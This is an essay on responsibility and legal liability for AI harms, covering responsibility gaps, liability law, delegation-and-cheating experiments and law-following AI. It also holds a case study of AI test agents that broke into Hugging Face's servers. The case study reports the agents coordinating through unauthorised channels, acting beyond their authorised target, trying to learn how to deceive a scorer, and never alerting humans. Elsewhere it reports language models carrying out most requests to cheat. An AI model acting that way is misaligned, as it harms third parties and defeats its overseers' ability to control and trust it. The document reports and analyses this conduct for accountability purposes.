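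*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp among those who challenge the idea of a responsibility gap. They argue that some of the harm machines do is blameless, and that blame for the rest is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made the machine what it is. They suggest that what may be missing is control. In their view, developers should build a machine so that its risks are morally acceptable, and a machine has a "control gap" if its control over its own behaviour falls short of that standard.

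Treating the problem as a control gap makes alignment relevant, because a control gap is a defect in the machine that engineers can reduce. If the problem were only that nobody can be blamed, a better-behaved machine would cause fewer harms but leave the philosophical problem unsolved. Even if engineers narrow the control gap, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people who would bear the risk may disagree with those who would profit from it.

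*Tragic Choices* argues, more unusually, that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some decisions are terrible whatever one chooses, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator, and handing these to a machine could spare people a moral burden. That may be kind to the doctor, but it seems less kind to the family of the patient who doesn't get the ventilator, since they may want a human being to explain the choice to them.

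In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) gives the most direct answer to whether a machine's goals excuse people. He grants that some AI systems have goals. On a functionalist view of the mind, a state counts as a goal if it plays the right part in producing behaviour, whatever the system is made of. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, has a goal on this view because it represents the position on the board, has winning as its aim, and picks moves that lead to it.

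AlphaGo Zero's goals make it an agent, but only what Köhler calls a minimal agent, one that can act but lacks the capacities needed for moral responsibility. Animals and children are minimal agents too, and a dog's goals do not excuse its owner. Köhler thinks we should treat AI systems the same way, as instruments that happen to have some agency.

Köhler developed this view in reply to Sven Nyholm, who thinks that people and AI systems act together and that the human, as supervisor, bears the responsibility. In Nyholm's example, an adult robs a bank with a child, who carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. Köhler agrees that the adult is responsible, but doubts that present-day AI systems can do things together with anyone in the way that two friends go for a walk together. Their disagreement hardly matters for accountability, because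 both accept that the machine has goals and both hold the human responsible.

Matthias would point out that the comparison with animals has a limit, because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what to expect. If a breeder sells a family a dog as gentle, knowing it has been trained to attack, the breeder is responsible and the family is not. If neither could have known, perhaps no one is. So the fact that a learned goal belongs to the system doesn't by itself excuse people. The goal may excuse those who could not have found out about it, and it may also show that somebody else was responsible.

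Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, doubt even this appeal to knowledge. They call the conditions of knowledge and control a red herring, since research in cognitive science suggests that people often understand and control their own behaviour poorly, and we hold them responsible anyway. They think a gap in vulnerability matters more. A person who does harm is exposed to other people's anger and disappointment and may change because of it. An AI system is not exposed in that way, which is also why it was a poor candidate for the actor in Bovens's definition of accountability.

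### Tracking and tracing

If a machine's goals don't automatically excuse anyone, it would help to know what people must do to stay responsible for the machine. Campaigners and diplomats agreed that autonomous weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what this meant. For example, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in the decision but doesn't meaningfully control it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer two conditions for such control.

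The first condition, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the situation, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking what its makers cared about.

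The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

Suppose two towns use AI systems to decide which roads to salt on icy nights. Both councils want to prevent crashes, especially on roads that ambulances use. In Northfield, the system does this well. When a clinic opens on a hill, the system starts salting the hill, and when the clinic moves, it salts the roads near the new site instead. But the firm that built the system has closed. The council's staff assume that somebody else is monitoring it, and nobody knows what might cause it to make mistakes. One night it misses a bridge and a driver is killed. Her family can't find anyone who understands why the system missed the bridge,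 or who thought it was their job to understand it.

In Southfield, the system has learned to salt the roads where residents phone to complain, because complaints and ice went together in the old records, so lanes that draw no complaints stay icy. The council's engineer has worked this out and warned residents. She sends out a lorry manually when she can, and is keeping the system for one more winter because the alternative is worse. She accepts that if someone crashes on one of those lanes, people will want an explanation from her.

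Tracking and tracing can occur separately. Northfield has only tracking, since its system serves people's reasons well but nobody is answerable for it. In Southfield, somebody is fully answerable for a system that serves people's reasons badly, so it has only tracing. Many people would rather live in Northfield, but they might change their minds if something went wrong and nobody was answerable.

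Tracking resembles alignment, since both concern whether a system's behaviour fits what people want. But tracking also requires competence, so the medical chatbot with out-of-date drug tables would fail the tracking condition even though it was aligned in Christiano's sense. Tracking also leaves open whose reasons the system should respond to. They could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's, and they could be bad. A commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war satisfies both conditions and is guilty of an unlawful attack.

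Tracing is the part concerned with accountability, but it ensures only that someone could give an account. The Southfield engineer might meet the condition perfectly and never face a hearing. Tracing also requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use, so it can easily fail when these are split between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a hypothetical case that they count as a real responsibility gap. The programmers know exactly what a weapon can't do but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Better training for the commanders would close the gap, and so would a rule that the programmers must answer for how their weapon is used.

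Both conditions concern the system's learned goal. The engineer in Southfield could answer for her system only because she had found out what it was pursuing. Satisfying the tracing condition for a complex system requires this kind of knowledge, and alignment research is one way to get it. The condition doesn't reward companies for avoiding this knowledge, even though a developer that never investigates can truthfully say that it didn't know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that someone be "in the position to understand" the system, and a developer with the model, the staff and the tools to investigate it is in that position whether or not it does so.

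### What people do when they can set a goal

These arguments are about who ought to be responsible. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a well-known game to test how people behave when a machine carries out a wrong on their behalf. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which would earn 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 if all reported as sixes.

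Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The researchers ran the experiment with 597 Americans who had no choice about delegating, then with 801 who did, and got almost the same results. About half of the second group chose the program when it was available.

| How people used the machine | What they had to do | Approximate share who were honest |
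|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Report each roll | 95% |
| Writing rules | Say what to report for each number on the die | 75% |
| Choosing training data | Pick one of three sets of example reports | 50% |
| Setting a goal | Turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie explicitly to cheat, for example by telling the machine to report a six after a two, while those who used the dial only had to express an interest in profit. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people cheat without seeing themselves as cheats. The participants probably did not misunderstand what they were doing, at least with the training data, because a separate group mostly predicted correctly what each set of examples would lead the machine to do.

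The figure of 15% may overstate the effect. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so a random choice would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Some people who chose a middle setting may have considered it a reasonable compromise. However, the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels so that one end of the dial read "not prioritize profit at all". The stakes were also tiny, so the experiment can't show how a manager would behave with a bonus or a career at risk.

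The machine in this experiment had no hidden goal. For participants who used the dial, the program picked reports at random and adjusted them until they added up to the target implied by the dial. Participants had little reason to see a mind in it. They became less honest because they could name an outcome and leave the method to something else. A company does the same when it gives a system an objective. For example, a landlord can ask a system for fewer missed payments without having to write down "reject people from poor neighbourhoods".

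This makes the specified objective more important to accountability, because it may be the only record of what the person was prepared to accept. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a human. The position of the dial is recorded, whereas a hint to an employee may not be. They recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

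The results were less striking when people gave instructions in ordinary language. In a study of 390 people, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the share was not significantly higher for language models than for human agents. In a version about declaring income for tax, people told machines to declare 82.9% of it on average and told humans to declare 85.0%. So when people have to spell out their instructions, they don't seem much more willing to ask a machine to cheat than a human assistant.

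Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The most effective safeguard in both games was an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, added to the end of the user's message. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective for three of the four models. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates probably don't describe current systems.

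A boss who wants something dishonest done has usually needed other people's help, and some of them refuse. A machine that does whatever its principal asks removes that obstacle. Whether a model has a stable tendency to refuse is a fact about its goals in the thin sense. It greatly affects how much cheating happens, but not whether the boss was wrong to ask.

### Whom onlookers blame

Köbis and colleagues studied the people who give instructions to AI systems. The objection that talking about what these systems want excuses their builders concerns everyone else, including the customers, voters and jurors who decide whom to blame.

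In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo asked participants how much they blamed an AI, its programmer, the company and the government in cases based on real events, such as software that put racist labels on photographs. In some of the experiments, the AI was given a name, an age, a height and a hobby to make it seem more like a person. Participants who thought the AI had a more human-like mind blamed it more.

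Joo found that participants who saw a mind in the AI gave the company a smaller share of the blame when they had to divide it among the parties. When participants rated each party separately, seeing a mind in the AI did not reduce the company's blame. These results are compatible. If someone has divided 100 points of blame between the company and the programmer, 70 to 30, and then decides that the AI deserves 20, she has to take those points from the other two. On separate scales, she can blame the AI without blaming anyone else less. Both ways of assigning blame occur in practice, since a newspaper headline has room for only one culprit, while investigators can criticise as many parties as they like.

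*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) found some evidence that people excuse humans for what a machine does. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany considered a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an autonomous weapon chooses, for its own reasons, to bomb enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Participants were fairly willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the people who used it. But Sparrow designed the case to give humans little control over the weapon, so some of that leniency may have been justified rather than mistaken.

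The charge has some support, but people also go easier on a company when they think its system has no motives. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), ran eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. The participants included technology workers as well as members of the public. People were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a human had, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. This was mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

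A company can therefore benefit whether people think its system has a mind or is only a calculating machine. In the first case, they may put some of the blame on the system. In the second, they may be less angry because they feel that no one meant any harm. UnitedHealth's defence of Impact Pro as a good predictor of cost fits the second case, since it didn't suggest that the algorithm wanted anything. Gebru and colleagues are right that careless talk about agency can mislead people about who is responsible, but banning such talk wouldn't be enough to keep builders accountable.

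The experiments also provide little evidence about the thin sense of "want" that alignment researchers use, because having a hobby is very different from having a stable tendency to bring about some outcome. A better test would give people the same case of discrimination with different explanations. One group would read that the algorithm preferred men, another that it was a neutral statistical tool, and a third that it preferred men because the company had trained it on ten years of its own hiring decisions and never checked the result. The third explanation includes the most information about the system's goal, and it is the only one that describes what the company did.

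## How the law treats a machine's goals when it assigns liability

Someone hurt by an AI system can win compensation without establishing who deserves moral blame. She needs to show that a person or company is liable, that is, has a legal duty to pay for the harm or put it right. Some ways of showing this depend more than others on what anyone wanted or knew.

### Four routes to liability

Suppose a delivery firm buys a robot, and after a few weeks the robot learns to save time by cutting across a playground. It knocks over a child and breaks her arm.

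Her parents could try to show that somebody hurt her intentionally, even if nobody wished her harm. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) notes that American law also treats people as having intended a result if they knew it was practically certain and went ahead. The claim would probably still fail, because nobody at the firm knew that the robot would hit a child. The robot's own goal makes no difference, since a court looks at the intentions of the people and companies it can hold liable.

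The parents might do better with negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. A court would ask what a reasonable person in the firm's position would have foreseen and done, whatever the managers were actually thinking. American judges sometimes use a rule of thumb from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which it is careless to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose it would have cost $200 to mark the playground as off limits, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury costing $500,000. Then P × L is $500, and the firm was careless.

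The robot's learned goal can affect both sides of this comparison. A firm that has seen its robot favour shortcuts should assign a higher P than a firm whose robot keeps to the pavement. Better tools reduce B by making it cheaper to find out what a system has learned.

The parents could also sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product. In the United States, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. Courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, so the parents might argue that letting the robot learn any route is too dangerous to justify the few minutes it saves. This claim depends less on anyone's state of mind, although courts usually count only the risks the manufacturer could have foreseen.

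Finally, employers are responsible for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. If a human courier had carelessly run the child over on the same shortcut, the firm would have to pay even if it had chosen and trained him well. A robot isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't apply directly. To extend it, a court would have to decide whether the robot had been careless, and it isn't obvious what carelessness would mean for a robot.

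### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts compare what the robot did with what a careful person would have done, then hold the people who used it responsible. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and they think replacing a human worker with a program should not reduce the care owed to others. For example, a firm that uses AI to advise clients who depend on that advice would owe them the same high standard of care as a human adviser.

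The main worry is about areas of law where liability depends on intention. An American politician who sues a newspaper over a false story has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for the politician but has no intentions, nobody can prove malice, and the company behind the chatbot might never have to pay.

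Ayres and Balkin borrow two methods that courts already use for corporations, which have no single mind. A court can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

They use the second method for the invented criminal record. They think the chatbot resembles a badly designed product more than a reckless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, test for defamatory answers, filter them out and keep the system up to date. Often one company trains the original model, another adapts it and a third sells access. Each would owe a duty suited to its role. A person who asks a chatbot for a smear and then publishes it has intentions of her own, so ordinary defamation law would apply to her, with some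 adjustments.

Ayres and Balkin's main argument rests on the law's reason for considering a speaker's intent. The malice rule protects people's freedom to speak, because people who feared paying for every honest mistake would hold back some things worth hearing. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's programs have no such freedom to protect. Their argument would hold even if a chatbot had goals in the thin sense, because there would still be no reason to worry about discouraging it from speaking.

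But a company that has to pay damages for its chatbot's careless falsehoods about politicians may block true statements about them too, which would hurt its users. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests don't excuse a human speaker who maliciously defames someone. They are right, but the malice rule exists mainly to protect honest mistakes, which their reply doesn't address.

Gervais and Nay (*The Phantom Agent*, 2026) would give the machine's own behaviour more weight. They draw on experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and formed strategies, and propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They don't think this requires making AI systems legal persons. A court applying Ayres and Balkin's presumption needs to know only which consequences were foreseeable, whereas a court applying a test based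 on goal persistence might need expert evidence about what the system was pursuing. The experts could then face Rajcic and Søgaard's problem that several descriptions of a goal fit the same behaviour.

### Blaming the machine in court

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, AB 316, mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

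Claimants still have a good deal to prove under AB 316. People in California were already responsible for injuries they caused through lack of ordinary care, according to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025). The parents in the playground case would still have to show a lack of care or a defect. Defendants can still make other arguments, including about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Although the delivery firm could not argue that the robot took the shortcut of its own accord, it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the shortcut.

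A good lawyer may be able to turn the first argument into the second, depending on how narrowly the court describes the harm. Anyone could have foreseen that a robot trained to deliver quickly might take shortcuts where people walk, even if hardly anyone could have foreseen that this robot would start crossing this playground in its third week. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or obscure way. It argues that accepting this defense would put responsibility in the wrong place.

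Alignment research makes it harder for developers to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a harm. Since the CoinRun experiments, researchers have published many examples of trained systems that pursue something other than what their designers specified. A developer can still say that it didn't expect a particular harm, but it can hardly say that nobody knew a system could learn the wrong goal.

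Courts may not need a statute to reject the excuse that the machine did it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket, but the policy on another page of the site did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

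In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

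Air Canada barely defended itself against this small claim. It didn't explain why it should escape liability or tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. A better-prepared company might do better in a harder case. But the tribunal found carelessness without examining how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, let alone the chatbot's goals. That comes close to a duty on companies to make sure their chatbots answer customers' questions accurately.

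### Liability without fault in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it took all reasonable care. The directive classes software, including AI systems, as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Listing every conceivable side effect in the instructions is not enough to make a defective product safe.

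When courts assess a product's safety, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release. Lawmakers added in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So the maker of Matthias's robot pet could not escape liability just because the company hadn't predicted the galloping.

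The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still requires claimants to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Claimants don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, so they can win without establishing what goals it had learned.

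The learned goal is more likely to come up in the manufacturer's defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A company gains nothing by choosing not to look for a hidden goal, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered it. As researchers get better at finding such goals, fewer companies will be able to use this defence. The relevant period includes the time when the product is within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that keeps updating its model would therefore be unwise to rely on what researchers knew at its release.

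The defence would still cover a goal that the best available methods could not reveal. Member states can exclude the defence by keeping older laws that already do so or, for particular types of product, by passing new ones in the public interest.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products put on the market after December 8, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. In June, only about a third of member states had published draft bills, as Jones Day reported in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Claimants in some countries may therefore have to wait for late national laws.

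The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination by itself. If a landlord's screening system unfairly rejected a woman, she would have to rely on other laws.

### Discrimination that nobody intended

American discrimination law distinguishes between intending a result and causing it. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or age. Disparate impact means using a practice that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification, whatever its purpose. In race and sex cases, an employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, and the worker can respond that another practice would serve the employer equally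 well and do less harm.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which replied that it only sold software and was not the employer.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case go ahead. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. She treated the company, not its software, as the agent, but she also found nothing in the statutes that distinguished between handing a task to "an automated agent versus a live human one". A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one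 to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet has no role in deciding whom to hire.

Lin gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical case in which a vendor sells employers a tool that it knows will reject everyone who went to a historically Black college. The employers don't know this and don't intend to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap. Lin closed it with existing law, in which Congress had defined "employer" to include an employer's agents.

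In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its software's effects, but Lin ruled that awareness was not enough to show intent. Discrimination law is stricter here than the tort rule Ayres and Balkin cite, which treats people as intending a result if they know it is practically certain.

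Lin looked for discriminatory intent in the company, not in the software. Considering the machine's goals could change the outcome. Karvonen and Marks found models that changed their hiring decisions when only the signs of an applicant's race or gender changed. If a human recruiter did that on purpose, it would clearly be disparate treatment. If a company uses such a model without knowing it does this, the applicant has to rely on disparate impact. But if courts attributed the model's tendencies to the company, as Gervais and Nay's approach might allow, the same evidence could support a claim of disparate treatment.

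Evidence about what a model has learned can also support a disparate impact claim. The claimant has to identify a particular practice and show that it caused the disparity. Workday objected that its tools vary between employers, but Lin found it plausible that they had a common component because so many different companies had rejected Mobley. A bias that persists across employers and job descriptions is good evidence of a common component, whether the bias is a goal or a constant error like the thermometer's.

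In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). No court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies it and told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. Even so, the tools could still have a disparate impact, as Impact Pro did without using race.

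The best evidence may never become public. In June 2026, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's coverage of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company that involves its lawyers in the right way can therefore test its system for bias and keep the results from the people suing it. The European directive's disclosure rules might not change this, because they also protect legal privilege.

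### What the federal retreat leaves

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on disparate impact. It directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC's guidance on checking AI hiring tools for adverse effects on protected groups is also gone.

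An executive order can't repeal a statute, and private claimants can still sue. According to HR Dive, Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. States can also enforce their own laws, as New York's regulators threatened to do over Impact Pro.

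But the order most affects cases of unintended bias. If nobody meant a model to discriminate, disparate impact is usually the only federal claim available, and federal agencies are under orders not to use it. Applicants have to bring such cases themselves, and few have. Experts have said this may be because many people don't know when an employer has used AI and because such suits are complicated, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Unlike a private lawsuit, an agency investigation doesn't need a rejected applicant who suspects the system.

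### Designing AI systems to obey the law

The rules so far apply to people and companies. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should also design AI agents to obey the law themselves. By "AI agents" they mean systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. People use computers to commit crimes and other legal wrongs, so these agents will be able to commit them too. A law-following agent would serve its principal within the law and refuse orders to break it.

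The experiments by Köbis and colleagues give one reason to want AI systems that refuse to help with wrongdoing. Human assistants often refused to cheat for their principals, while the language models of the time mostly complied. Liability can punish a dishonest boss afterwards, but it doesn't make an assistant refuse. It is also poor protection against people powerful enough to ignore the courts, such as a head of government who wants AI agents to spy on opponents.

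In *Moffatt*, the tribunal could ignore what the chatbot was trying to do, but O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal works only if the agent has a stable tendency to obey the law in situations its developers never tested. Instilling that tendency is an alignment problem, with the law as part of what the agent is aligned to. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training an agent on examples of crimes to avoid won't be enough, since training on near-copies of a test did little to improve behaviour outside that test.

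Many laws also define an offence by what someone knew or intended. A false statement to an investor may be fraud if the speaker knows it is false, but an innocent mistake otherwise. Before an AI agent can obey a law against fraud, someone has to decide what it means for the agent to know that a statement is false. Lawmakers could borrow Ayres and Balkin's objective standards and require the agent to take as much care over its statements as a reasonable person would.

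An agent that follows the law could still cause harm that the law allows. It might help a landlord find the most profitable tenants to evict, if the evictions were legal. In a country with cruel laws, an agent that followed all of them would help carry out cruelty, so the harm it does depends heavily on which laws developers have it follow.

Companies might also use the agent's legal duties as a new excuse, by saying that the agent broke the law and they didn't. An agent has no money of its own to pay a victim. AB 316 should block this excuse in California, at least in lawsuits over harm. Elsewhere, lawmakers could make the developer liable for selling an agent that commits fraud on request, just as a carmaker is liable for selling a car with bad brakes.

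## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside researchers investigated what the agents had been trying to do, and California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the company's conduct. By comparing the investigation with the lawsuit, we can see how much the agents' goals matter in deciding who should answer for the harm.

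### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specific flaw in a program. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that they wouldn't mask what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

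Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

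According to California, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. In a technical report on August 26, OpenAI said that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied Hugging Face users' private data, took over a program that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and stored material in a stranger's account at a company OpenAI did not name.

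Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents wanted to learn how to fool the test's scorer, whereas OpenAI describes them roughly as trying to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because the flaw they had to use did not give access to the flag. Within hours, they had worked out what the flags must be without using the flaws. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues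 at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

The agents attacked another company to learn how to deceive a scorer that ran such a check, but OpenAI had never set one up. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, though the two were often hard to tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard describe this problem, in which several goals fit the same behaviour, but Hugging Face lost the same data whichever motive the agents had.

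Wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did, either. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of getting one, because the results might help hundreds of other agents. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server", which did not include Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged the same limit but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, saying it would be manipulative, although this agent was probably involved in the hacking. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

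These findings deserve some caution. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

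### Why training produced this behaviour

OpenAI attributes the break-in to having rewarded similar behaviour during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the underlying system and changed the time there. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

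OpenAI's researchers reviewed the records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Sharing information through unauthorised channels had also become more serious. They think this grew out of training in which agents were meant to collaborate through an official tool. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent, which is useful on hard problems but can be dangerous when a task is impossible. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

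This fits the thin sense of "want" fairly well. The models tended to get around obstacles by whatever means worked, in tasks as different as copying software and changing the time on a post. But this tendency depended heavily on context. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. So it would be misleading to describe the agents as determined to break into other companies regardless of what anyone told them.

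Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this explanation in the same depth, so for now anyone who wants to know why the agents behaved this way has to rely mainly on the company that trained them. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent researchers to investigate such causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and to check whether the developer's remedy would work.

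### What OpenAI knew beforehand

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted an alert on June 27, but OpenAI's chronology begins earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another |
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
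| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity put an internal service out of action, and staff found that someone had gained an administrator's control of it |
| July 7 | After repairs, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
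| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |

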